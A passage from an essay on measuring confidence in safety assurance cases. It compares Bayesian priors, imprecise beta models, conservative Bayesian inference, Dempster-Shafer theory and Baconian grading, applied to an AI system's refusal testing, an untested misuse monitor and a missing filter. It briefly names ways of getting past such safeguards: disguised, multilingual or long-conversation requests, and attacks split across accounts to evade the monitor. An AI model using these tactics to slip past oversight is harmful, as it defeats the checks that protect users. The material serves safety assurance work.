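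The result then depends on where the prior came from. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that commercial aircraft software relies on a strong prior because showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. If engineers are already 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* failure-free hours likely. Without that confidence, they would make only another *n* likely. But Bloomfield and Rushby insist that engineers must justify this prior confidence with evidence, such as formal verification.

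The same standard would allow an informative prior for S2 if, say, the developer had test results for ten similar monitors at other companies. Those results would be indirect evidence about S2 and belong in the assurance case, where a reviewer can challenge their relevance. An engineer's feeling that monitors usually work does not meet the standard.

### Is a uniform prior neutral?

Norton (2010) argues in *Cosmic Confusions* that no probability distribution can represent completely neutral evidence. The probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 1, so a low probability for the claim requires a high one for its denial. He accuses Bayesians of confusing evidence that doesn't support a claim with evidence that supports its denial. If he is right, a cautious developer who always uses a uniform prior instead of an optimistic one still can't represent neutral evidence.

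Norton's examples come from cosmology, but S2 has the same problem. Suppose the standard is a failure rate of at most 1%. Before anyone has examined the monitor, the uniform prior gives it a probability of 0.01 of meeting the standard and 0.99 of missing it. A reviewer who saw "99% likely to miss the standard" could reasonably think somebody had found a gap.

The uniform prior also depends on how the question is put. Norton shows that a single probability distribution cannot express indifference about both a quantity and its square. A second engineer, who knows as little about the monitor as the first, might think about the chance that an attacker evades it twice in a row, which is the square of the failure rate if the attempts are independent. Spreading belief evenly over that chance gives a probability of 0.0001 that S2 meets the 1% standard. A third engineer, who knows equally little but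 treats "meets the standard" as a yes-or-no question, would choose 0.5.

Some Bayesians accept that priors are personal opinions and expect evidence to outweigh them over time. This happens in S1, where the mean failure rate is 0.0033 with the uniform prior and 0.0032 with Beta(1, 9). Norton objects that opinions can survive in the short run, and gives an example in which arbitrary priors of 0.00095 and 0.00005 become posteriors of 0.95 and 0.05 once evidence has ruled out every other possibility. S2 is more extreme because it has no evidence, so switching from the uniform prior to Beta(1, 9) moves the mean from 0.50 to 0.10.

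A developer can use this difference as a simple check by repeating the calculation with another reasonable prior. If the answer changes a lot, the evidence contributes little. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, answers Norton by representing ignorance with sets of probabilities.

### Measuring what the evidence added

The check with a second prior requires more work, and there is a more direct way to see whether a probability came from evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a high posterior may only reflect a high prior. They recommend confirmation measures, which compare how things stood with and without the evidence. Three of them are:

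- Good's measure: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not-C)]
- Keynes's measure: log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells's measure: P(C | E) − P(C)

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. Keynes's is the logarithm of the posterior divided by the prior, and Eells's is the posterior minus the prior. For an untested claim, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so all three measures are 0, whether the prior was 0.01 or 0.99.

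The table applies them to the example, using a uniform prior, base-10 logarithms, and the claim that each safeguard fails at most 1% of the time.

| Safeguard | Prior | Posterior | Good | Keynes | Eells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| S2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁴² | −40 | −40 | −0.01 |

S2 and S3 both have posteriors close to zero, so a reviewer who looked only at the posteriors might treat both as failures. Good's and Keynes's measures separate them clearly. Eells's measure barely does, because a probability that starts at 0.01 can't fall by more than 0.01. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different measures can rank cases differently, but expect the measures to agree when evidence strongly supports a claim, which is what an author usually wants to show. The choice of measure matters more for telling a known gap from an untested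 claim.

Assessors do not need exact probabilities to use these measures. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a scale of words, each with a number, such as 0.5 for "neutral", 0.9 for "confident" and 0.99 for "very confident". If an expert moves from neutral to confident, Keynes's measure is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", and Good's measure is 0.95. To estimate Good's measure directly, the expert also has to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

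They also use the measures to choose the next piece of evidence. The best evidence would be surprising if the claim were false, even given the evidence already collected. After many successful tests, another success of the same kind would not be surprising, so they suggest a different method, such as analysing the code without running it.

However, a tested claim can also score zero. The uniform prior gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the comparison safeguard fails no more than half the time. After 10 failures in 20 trials, the probability is still 0.5, so all three measures are zero. This claim is inconclusive, and a reviewer would have to look at the number of trials to distinguish it from an untested one.

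The later paper *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) puts these steps in order. Assessors first check whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its denial, and only then use the posterior as their confidence in the claim. They must also resolve any part of the argument marked as unfinished before they assign probabilities. If the author had marked S2 as unfinished, assessors would therefore have to resolve it before giving it a probability.

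Bloomfield and Rushby still think numbers can be useful. They cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where different understandings of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to a major strategic failure. But they also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the uncertainty, although engineers had serious concerns about how the O-ring seals would behave in the cold.

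### A proof at 50% because nobody has checked it

In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, published in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's journal, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) explicitly assign a probability to an unchecked proof. Their example is a claim that a complex algorithm is correct, supported by test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that the test results are accurate, but the results provide only 17% support for the claim because no finite set of tests could cover everything the algorithm might do. The proof would fully support the claim if it were correct, but they are only 50% confident in it "because it has not yet been checked".

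They combine the two with a formula called noisy-OR, which treats each piece of evidence as an independent way to support the claim. Leaving out an optional term for confidence from other sources, the result is:

1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.58

The tests alone would give 0.15. The proof therefore adds 43 percentage points, even though nobody has checked it.

The only reason Hobbs and colleagues give for the 50% is that the proof has not been checked, which reflects the reviewers' progress rather than how often proofs are wrong. The same figure could be a reasonable estimate if a reviewer knew from experience that about half of such proofs turn out to be correct. It would also be 50% if an expert had read the proof and found a step that seemed as likely to be wrong as right.

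Hobbs and colleagues reasonably defend such figures as "starting points to be manipulated rather than accurate values". They use them for sensitivity analysis, which shows where more work would most increase confidence in the top claim. In this example, the analysis correctly shows that the team should check the proof, because a successful check would raise the total from 0.58 to 1, while complete certainty about the accuracy of the test results would add less than one percentage point.

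But this depends on the initial probability being modest. If the author had given the unchecked proof a probability of 0.95, the total would already be 0.96, and a successful check could add only 0.04. The team might then reasonably decide to work on something else, leaving the proof unchecked because somebody had guessed that it was probably fine.

The same article describes a remedy that doesn't depend on the guess. Hobbs and colleagues add details to each piece of evidence, such as who produced it, who approved it and when. A program searches these details for warning signs, including documents that nobody has approved. In their railway example, it flagged a 29-page report that a reviewer had approved in under three hours, and calculated that doubting all her approvals would cut confidence in the top claim by about 68%. A similar field for the date of the last relevant test would be empty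 for S2, and a program could flag it whatever probability the author had chosen.

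## Can a probability range show that nothing is known?

With a uniform prior, the untested monitor in S2 has a mean failure rate of 0.5, the same as a safeguard that failed 10 of 20 trials. A reviewer could tell them apart if each safeguard had a lowest and a highest estimate that start far apart and move closer as results come in. Statisticians and safety engineers have developed several such methods, which differ in where the two estimates come from and how much the reviewer must assume before the first test.

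### A range from trial counts

In *Inferences from multinomial data* (1996), the statistician Peter Walley began with the chance that the next marble drawn from a bag with unknown contents will be red. A uniform prior gives 1/2 if the possible colours are listed as "red" and "other", but 1/3 if they are listed as "red", "blue" and "other". Walley wanted an answer that does not depend on how people list the possibilities. Engineers who describe the failure rate of S2 in different ways have the same problem.

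His solution was to use a whole set of priors at once. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, explains the mathematics. If a safeguard can only succeed or fail, the set contains every beta distribution whose two parameters add up to a fixed number *s*. Each one has the form Beta(*st*, *s*(1 − *t*)), where *t* is the mean failure rate before any trials and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. After *k* failures in *n* trials, the mean becomes (*k* + *st*)/(*n* + *s*). Letting *t* approach 0 and then 1 gives the two ends of the range:

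*k*/(*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*)/(*n* + *s*)

This is the imprecise beta model. The width of the range is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so it depends only on *s* and the number of trials. With *s* = 2, the example looks like this:

| Safeguard | Failures / trials | Range of mean failure rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: refusals | 0 / 300 | 0 to 0.0066 | 0.0066 |
| S2: monitor | none run | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Comparison safeguard | 10 / 20 | 0.455 to 0.545 | 0.091 |
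| S3: missing filter | 20 / 20 | 0.909 to 1 | 0.091 |

S2 now looks different from every other entry in the table. Bernard points out that a single symmetrical prior gives a probability of 1/2 for the next result both before any trials and after 100 successes and 100 failures. The range would distinguish these situations, because its width would shrink from 1 to about 0.01. Ten clean trials of the monitor would narrow S2's range to between 0 and 0.17.

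However, the formula counts only trials. If the inspector in S3 had stopped after finding no filter, *n* would be zero and S3 would have a range of 0 to 1, just like S2, even though the developer would know that the filter was missing. The developer would have to record the inspection somewhere else.

The formula also gives a range for irrelevant trials, so a person still has to decide which trials test the claim. If the monitor had caught 300 attacks from single accounts and someone entered these under S2, the range would be 0 to 0.0066 and S2 would look as well supported as S1.

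### How quickly the range should narrow

The number *s* controls how quickly the range narrows. It takes *s* trials to halve the initial width. If *s* is close to zero, a single clean attempt brings both ends of the range almost to zero, as if one success proved that a safeguard never fails. If *s* is very large, hundreds of trials hardly move the range. Bernard recommends setting *s* to 1 or 2.

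Even the choice of *s* can change a verdict. Each prior in the set gives a probability that S1 fails at most 1% of the time. These probabilities run from 0.95 to 1 with *s* = 1, and from 0.80 to 1 with *s* = 2. Bernard explains that *s* = 1 reproduces standard confidence limits, which is why 0.95 matches the 95% bound of 0.99% for 300 clean attempts. A developer who requires 95% confidence could therefore pass S1 with *s* = 1 and fail it with *s* = 2 on the same evidence. To prevent this, the developer should choose both *s* and the tolerable failure rate before the test. The choice of *s* doesn't affect the range for S2, which is always 0 to 1.

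A value of 2 may be too low for a safeguard with no failures. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) concerns faults that disable several components at once, which engineers rarely observe. It concludes that with *s* = 2 the model learns too fast from zero counts, and argues for using a range of values of *s*. That study used informative priors, so its conclusion may not fully apply to S1. But if the developer allowed values up to 10, the top of the range for S1 would rise from 0.0066 to 0.032, which is above a tolerable rate of 1%.

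### Why complete ignorance prevents learning

Dropping *s* and allowing every possible prior would prevent any amount of evidence from narrowing the range, even though it might seem more honest. Suppose the claim is that the monitor works, and the reviewer allows every prior from 0 to 1. The monitor then passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 9. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.9, but a prior of 0.1 rises only to 0.5, and a prior of 0.001 rises to about 0.009. Every posterior between 0 and 1 can be reached from some prior, so the range is still 0 to 1. A hundred more successes would not narrow it, because the set always contains priors low enough to outweigh them.

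Philosophers call this belief inertia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the proof and quotes Walley's reply that a completely uninformative prior is a trivial model of a trivial state, and nobody should expect it to be useful in practice. Susanna Rinard went further and argued that such a prior is never a legitimate state of belief.

The imprecise beta model avoids the problem by assuming slightly less ignorance. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains that the model represents complete ignorance about the next outcome but not about the underlying failure rate, because it allows only beta distributions with a fixed *s*. With *s* = 2, every prior in the set has the weight of two imaginary trials, so 300 real trials easily outweigh it.

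But this works only if testers can see each outcome without error. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) proved that the model stops learning if an observation can be wrong in either direction, however rarely. Its example is a medical test that occasionally misdiagnoses both healthy and ill patients. After any number of results, the probability range for the next patient is still 0 to 1.

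The same would happen to S1 if an automated grader read the model's 300 answers and mislabelled one in a thousand. A run of 300 grading mistakes is extremely unlikely, but some priors in the set put the probability that the model always fails so close to 1 that 300 mistakes would still be the better explanation. S1's range would go back to 0 to 1, as if S1 had never been tested.

Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should look for models of very weak belief that are stronger than near-ignorance. One option is to exclude the most extreme priors, for example by keeping *t* between 0.05 and 0.95. The model could then learn from the grader's results, and S2 would start with a range of 0.05 to 0.95. The developer would have to defend these two limits without any evidence about the monitor, even though the restriction seems small.

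### When new evidence widens the range

A range can also become wider after a test, which philosophers call dilation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a puzzle by Roger White. White takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true one on the heads side. He paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, and it lands with the statement facing up. Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads only if the statement is true, and since you know nothing about the statement, the probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1. The range would widen in the same way if the denial faced up.

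An assurance case can produce the same effect. Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that a new filter works, because half of the supplier's earlier filters did. The filter then passes a test, but nobody has validated the test oracle that judged the result. If the oracle is right with probability *q* whether or not the filter works, the reviewer's confidence after a pass is *q*. If nothing is known about *q*, that confidence now ranges from 0 to 1, as it would after a fail.

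White thought this result discredited imprecise probability, because irrelevant information should not change anyone's opinion. The usual defence is that the information is irrelevant only if *q* is exactly 0.5. A pass would be good news to a reviewer who trusted the oracle and bad news to one who thought it usually gave the wrong answer. The range covers all of these opinions. I think a practical reviewer would leave the result out until somebody had checked the oracle.

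Dilation also makes the width of a range an unreliable guide to how much evidence exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a range can be narrow for reasons other than the amount of evidence. White's coin was fair, so the probability of heads was exactly 1/2 before anyone had tossed it. In the filter example, the claim has a range of 0 to 1 even after a test. A range of 0 to 1 for S2 therefore means that the developer's beliefs put no limits on the monitor's failure rate, but a reviewer needs the number of relevant trials to know whether anyone has tested the claim.

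### Taking the worst case

A developer often knows something before testing, but not enough to specify a full prior distribution. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) considered an expert who can state only a claim about how often a system fails and their confidence in that claim. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only such partial beliefs as they can defend, considers every prior distribution that fits those beliefs, and reports the least favourable result.

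*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) explains why asking experts for less than a detailed prior is sensible. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in safety-critical software sees few products and rarely learns their true failure rates, so such a prior would be mostly guesswork.

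Their method can start from a single belief, the probability that a system never fails. Suppose a developer can defend a probability of 0.5 that a safeguard never fails, and can say nothing about its failure rate if it does sometimes fail. If that rate is *q* per attempt, the chance of getting through 300 independent attempts is *y* = (1 − *q*)^300. Before any test, the chance of getting through the next 300 attempts is therefore:

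0.5 + 0.5 × (average of *y*)

In the worst case, an imperfect safeguard always fails, so *y* is 0 and the guaranteed chance is 0.50. After 300 clean attempts, Bayes' rule gives a different expression for the next 300:

[0.5 + 0.5 × (average of *y*²)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (average of *y*)]

The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of their average. So for any given average of *y*, the result is lowest when *y* has a single value, and the expression becomes (1 + *y*²)/(1 + *y*). The guaranteed chance is the minimum of this expression, which is 0.83 at *y* = √2 − 1 (about 0.41), up from 0.50.

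The worst failure rate is about 1 in 341, because a safeguard that failed much more often would probably have failed during the test, and one that failed much less often would probably get through the next 300 attempts. Strigini and Povyakalo describe the same result for a fleet of cars that runs for a year without a failure. With a prior belief of 0.5 that the system has no faults, the chance of a second year without a failure is at least 80%.

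The guarantee depends heavily on the starting belief, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Prior belief that the safeguard never fails | Guaranteed chance of surviving the next 300 attempts, untested | The same, after 300 clean attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The top row is another example of belief inertia, because a developer who can defend no belief gets no guarantee, however many attempts succeed. For an untested safeguard, the guarantee equals the starting belief. An engineer who is 90% sure that the untested monitor in S2 never fails therefore gets a better figure for it than a colleague who starts out 50% sure that another safeguard never fails and then sees 300 attempts without a failure. The method is conservative about everything the developer does not specify, but it takes the stated belief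 as given.

A belief of 0.5 for S1 is also hard to justify. Strigini and Povyakalo are considering products simple enough to be free of faults, made by a process with a good record or checked by methods known to catch most faults. A simple filter that blocks every request from the third-party tool might plausibly be fault-free, but a language model could not plausibly refuse every harmful request in every possible wording. They also outline a version for almost fault-free systems, which starts from a belief that the failure rate is very close to zero.

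They warn against reusing one question's worst-case prior for a different question. Under the prior that gives the 0.83, the probability that the safeguard never fails also rises, from 0.5 to 0.71. The 0.71 should not be reported as a cautious figure, because another prior gives a lower one. If an imperfect safeguard fails only once in a billion attempts, 300 clean attempts are almost no evidence that the safeguard is perfect, and the probability stays at 0.5.

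The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but testers who try 300 small variations of one request may learn little more than they would from a single attempt. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) reports that when assessors doubt this assumption, their guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is below a bound can rise to a peak as clean tests accumulate, then fall towards zero. A good but imperfect system with independent results would eventually fail, whereas a bad system can produce an endless clean run if each result tends to repeat the last one, so in the worst case a very long clean run is evidence of the bad system.

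This does not happen if the assessor believes the system may be perfect, since a perfect system also never fails. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor is 70% confident has no faults. Clean tests then raise the assessor's guaranteed confidence and never lower it, although that confidence levels off below certainty.

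### From winter roads to summer roads

Researchers have applied conservative Bayesian inference to autonomous vehicles since at least 2019, when Zhao, Robu and colleagues argued that it could use knowledge gained before road testing. Without such knowledge, showing a very low accident rate would take an infeasible number of miles. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) recommends the method for systems that contain neural networks. It warns that a uniform prior, or the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, can be dangerously optimistic when there are few or no failures. For S1, the Jeffreys prior would halve the mean failure rate, from 0.0033 to 0.0017, without any new evidence.

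A more recent application concerns a claim that nobody has tested directly. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven safely in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. Developers usually count all of the earlier driving or none of it. The researchers instead ask how confident an assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old ones.

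In the numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident of this, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of driving in the new season and 14% in the old one. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The claim to support is weaker, that the vehicle fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the new season. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new season and no evidence from the old one, the guaranteed confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season raises it to about 0.899. Those 1,000 scenarios can replace only about 120 in the new season.

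This is a reasonable way to give indirect evidence some weight without treating it as a direct test. In the example, 500 clean scenarios in the old season raise confidence above 0.8 even if the vehicle has never driven in the new one. But this depends on believing that the new conditions are no worse. For S2, the developer would have to argue that the monitor handles split-up attacks at least as well as attacks from single accounts. That is hard to believe, because attackers split up their requests to make them harder to notice. The framework also assumes that the system has not changed, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work.

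A developer can also collect evidence during a limited deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small amount of driving to limit the risk and adds more as safe operation raises the guaranteed figure. This would work for S2 only if somebody could tell when the monitor had missed an attack, since missed attacks would otherwise be counted as safe operation.

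### Belief that nobody has committed

Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence, divides a reviewer's belief into support for a claim, support for its denial, and an uncommitted share, which together add up to 1. Because some belief can stay uncommitted, the theory avoids the problem that Norton found with ordinary probabilities, where weak support for a claim means strong support for its denial.

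Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, applied the theory to assurance cases. For each item of evidence, a reviewer separately rates their belief that it is sufficient to support its claim and their belief that it is insufficient. In the paper's example, these beliefs are 0.5 and 0.2, which leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Asking about insufficiency separately is meant to counter confirmation bias, for which the paper cites the Nimrod safety case.

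The computer scientist Audun Jøsang's subjective logic uses the same three shares and adds a way to calculate them from test results. After *r* successes and *f* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *f* + 2), disbelief is *f*/(*r* + *f* + 2), and uncommitted belief is 2/(*r* + *f* + 2). These shares are equivalent to the range from the imprecise beta model with *s* = 2, and the uncommitted share equals the width of that range.

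Subjective logic can also turn the three shares into one probability, which equals belief plus the uncommitted share times a base rate. The base rate is how likely success would be without any specific evidence, and the usual default is 0.5. The table shows the resulting probabilities for this default and for a more optimistic base rate of 0.9.

| Safeguard | Belief | Disbelief | Uncommitted | One probability, base rate 0.5 | One probability, base rate 0.9 |
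|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: refusals | 0.993 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| S2: monitor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 failures in 20 trials | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.091 | 0.773 | 0.809 |
| 10 failures in 20 trials | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| S3: missing filter | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.045 | 0.082 |

The three shares mark S2 as untested, but the conversion removes this information. With a base rate of 0.5, S2 again has the same score as the safeguard that failed half of its trials. Every figure in that column matches the mean success rate under a uniform prior. With a base rate of 0.9, S2 ranks above a safeguard that succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. A developer who uses subjective logic should therefore show reviewers all three shares, including in any summary or dashboard.

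Unlike the trial-count formula, this approach also lets a reviewer enter a judgment directly. After the inspection in S3, the reviewer could have put nearly all of their belief on failure without sending any requests. But a reviewer could also enter a belief of 0.8 for S2 because monitors usually work, which would leave an uncommitted share of at most 0.2 even though nobody had tested anything.

Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski tried to make such judgments easier to express. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe the method, assessors use a 24-point scale on which each point combines a decision about a claim with a level of confidence in that decision. Software converts the answers into Dempster–Shafer values and carries them up the argument. An assessor who has seen no evidence for S2 should choose the lowest level of confidence, whatever the decision.

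### Disputes over Dempster's rule

Reviewers often have several items of evidence for one claim. Dempster's rule, the original method for combining them, multiplies the shares from independent sources, discards the part where the sources contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that it adds up to 1. For two sources with beliefs *b*₁ and *b*₂, disbeliefs *d*₁ and *d*₂, and uncommitted shares *u*₁ and *u*₂, the combined belief is:

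(*b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂) / (1 − *b*₁*d*₂ − *d*₁*b*₂)

Two independent tests that each give a belief of 0.8 and no disbelief give a combined belief of 0.96. If the second test has not been run, its uncommitted share is 1 and the combined belief stays at 0.8. An unrun test should not raise confidence, so this is correct, but the result does not show that a planned test is missing. The rule is also unsuitable for claims that must all be true. Using it to combine S1 with S2 would give a result identical to S1.

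The scaling causes a better-known problem. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has a concussion. Each gives a brain tumour the remaining 1%. Since a tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain.

Ayoub and colleagues argue that their method avoids this problem because their three categories are not independent. Scaling can still hide a conflict, even though a claim that is either supported or not leaves no room for an unlikely third diagnosis. Suppose one test report gives a belief of 0.9 in a claim and another gives a disbelief of 0.9, each with 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule produces 0.47 for belief, 0.47 for disbelief and only 0.05 uncommitted. The uncommitted share has halved, although a sensible reviewer would be less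 sure what to think after reading both reports. A reviewer who looked only at the uncommitted share would miss that the claim is inconclusive.

Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, list five methods for assurance cases that use Dempster–Shafer theory. They warn that its combination rules can give unrealistic values when there are many beliefs to combine, and other researchers have published counterexamples. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the large number of alternative rules suggests that nobody has settled how to apply the theory. They accept it as a plausible way to evaluate evidence for a single claim, but reject it for the argument above the evidence, where they want assessors to check the logic and resolve doubts before calculating anything. This criticism applies to the three shares for S2 only when someone combines them with other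 shares.

### Recent work on machine learning

Despite these disputes, researchers still use subjective logic for machine-learning systems. *CUBICS* (2026) combines it with Bayesian statistics to estimate confidence in safety-relevant components, with autonomous driving as a main application. It models a separate failure probability for each kind of situation and uses subjective logic to link these statistics to the argument in a safety case. Separate estimates would help with S2. Attacks from single accounts and split-up attacks would each have their own record, so the uncommitted share for split-up attacks would stay at 1 even after hundreds of successes with single accounts. But the developer would still have to think to list split-up attacks as a separate situation.

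Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer to avoid numbers. They object that readers cannot tell from a number how it was chosen, and that calculations do not preserve information about how strong the knowledge behind it is. In their scheme, a claim counts as true or false only if strong knowledge supports that judgment, and otherwise it counts as uncertain.

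In the example, a machine-learning tool looks for cracks in photographs, and strong evidence shows that it finds about as many as human experts who look at the same photographs. But the top claim is that the tool matches experts who inspect the structure in person, and they may find more cracks that way than in photographs. This doubt is unresolved, so the top claim is uncertain.

Hafver and colleagues show how someone could turn their rule into a probability by treating complete ignorance as 0.5, and advise against it because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. If *A* is the result on photographs and *B* is the justification for applying it to inspections in person, the formula is:

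P(top claim) = P(*A*) × P(*B*) + 0.5 × (1 − P(*B*))

With P(*A*) = 1 and P(*B*) = 0.5, the top claim gets a probability of 0.75, even though nobody knows whether the comparison with photographs is fair. The word "uncertain" avoids this false precision, but it covers both untested claims and claims whose tests were inconclusive. A reviewer who saw "uncertain" next to S2 would know not to rely on the monitor, but would still have to ask whether anyone had tested it.

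## What does counting unanswered questions add?

A developer could list the questions that matter for a claim and record how many have answers, so reviewers don't have to ask whether anyone has tested it. This approach grew out of an old complaint that a probability can hide how much evidence it is based on.

### Keynes and the weight of evidence

Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, illustrated the problem with two urns. One holds equal numbers of black and white balls, and the other holds black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone drawing a ball would give white a probability of 1/2 in both cases, but would know more about the urn with equal numbers. Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight.

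Keynes compared probability to the difference between the favourable and unfavourable evidence, and weight to their sum. Relevant evidence can raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. With a uniform prior, the comparison safeguard that failed 10 of 20 trials has the same mean failure rate as S2, but its estimate has more weight because it is based on 20 results. The estimate for S2 has the lowest possible weight because nobody has any evidence about the monitor's performance.

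Weight does not show whether the evidence supports a claim or counts against it. Keynes argued that a claim and its denial always have the same weight, because whatever brings one closer to proof brings the other closer to disproof. S1 and S3 both have some weight, so a reviewer who knew only the weights could not tell that the refusals work and the filter is missing.

Weight also differs from a margin of error. In one of Keynes's examples, a quantity could be any whole number from 5 to 9, with 5 the most likely. New evidence then rules out 6 and 7. This adds weight, but the remaining values are more spread out, so the margin of error grows. A developer therefore can't reliably measure weight by the width of a range. Dilation causes the same problem for imprecise probability.

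Keynes offered no general way to measure weight. He thought people could compare two weights only in some cases, mainly when one body of evidence contains all of the other and more. The developer can say that a first relevant test would add weight to S2, but not whether S1's 300 attempts have more weight than S3's inspection and 20 trials. Keynes doubted that the idea had much practical use, partly because he found no principle for deciding when to stop collecting evidence. *On Keynes's conception of the weight of evidence* argues that people often decide when to stop by judging how complete their information is, which requires some estimate of what they don't know.

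### Cohen's ordered tests

In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen set out a way to grade evidence by its completeness. He called it Baconian after Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that a general rule gains little support from a list of favourable instances and much more from holding in varied circumstances. In *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (2016), Graydon explains the method with one of Cohen's examples.

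Karl von Frisch wanted to know whether bees can tell colours apart. He placed a transparent source of sugar on blue cardboard and tested whether bees would return to it. Bees that came back might have recognised the shape or smell of the food source instead of the colour, so von Frisch varied these as well.

Cohen called features like shape and smell relevant variables. Each field has its own list of them, and a variable belongs on the list if changing it is enough to falsify at least one general claim in the field. Researchers order the list, starting with the variable that seems most likely to expose a false claim. Test 1 varies only that variable, test 2 varies the first two together, and the last test varies all of them. A claim that passes test 3 has therefore also held up under the conditions of tests 1 and 2. A claim's Baconian grade is *i*|*n*, where *i* is the last test it passed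 and *n* is the number of tests on the list.

Repeating a test can't raise the grade. If von Frisch had repeated the trial with the same blue card a hundred times, he would have learned nothing about whether smell explained the result. A repeat can lower the grade, though, by showing that an earlier pass was a mistake.

The grade is a rank. A claim at 3|5 has more support than a similar claim at 2|5, but the grades don't show how much more. Cohen refused to treat the steps as equal because some variables matter more than others. In research on birds' plumage, for example, he thought the temperature was perhaps less relevant than whether a bird was mating. He also held that grades from different lists can't be compared, except at zero and at the maximum.

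### Grading the three subclaims

Suppose the developer lists five conditions for each subclaim. For S1, in order of how likely they are to make the model comply with a harmful request, they are:

1. The user disguises the purpose of the request.
2. The request comes late in a long conversation.
3. The request is in a language other than English.
4. The request comes with an attached document.
5. The user speaks instead of typing.

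Testers made the 300 attempts in three batches of 100. They varied only the disguise in the first batch, the disguise and conversation length in the second, and the disguise, length and language in the third. The model refused every time, but nobody tried documents or speech, so S1's grade is 3|5.

The 95% bound of 0.99% on S1's failure rate holds only if the attempts resemble real use, and this grade shows two ways in which they do not. Another 300 clean attempts of the same kinds would cut the bound to 0.5%, but the grade would stay at 3|5. Cohen made the same distinction for statistical claims in general. A larger sample gives more confidence in an estimate, but a higher grade requires new conditions.

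The grade has the opposite weakness, because it does not show how thorough each test was. If testers made 20 more attempts that combined attached documents with the first three conditions, and the model refused them all, S1 would rise to 4|5. But 20 refusals in 20 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14% when documents are attached. A reviewer needs to see both the grade and the number of attempts under each condition.

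S2 has a grade of 0|5 because nobody has run any of the tests on its list, which might include the number of accounts and the time between requests. S3 also has a grade of 0|5, because the safeguard failed the first test on its list, which was the inspector's 20 requests.

### The two meanings of zero

A zero on this scale means that a claim has no support, not that anyone has disproved it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein make this point in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012) about their adaptation of Cohen's system for assurance cases. Grigorova and Maibaum, in *On the Necessity of Evaluating Safety Evidence Weight*, describe the Baconian zero as a lack of proof and say that later evidence can raise it. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, a claim with zero probability stays at zero whatever the evidence.

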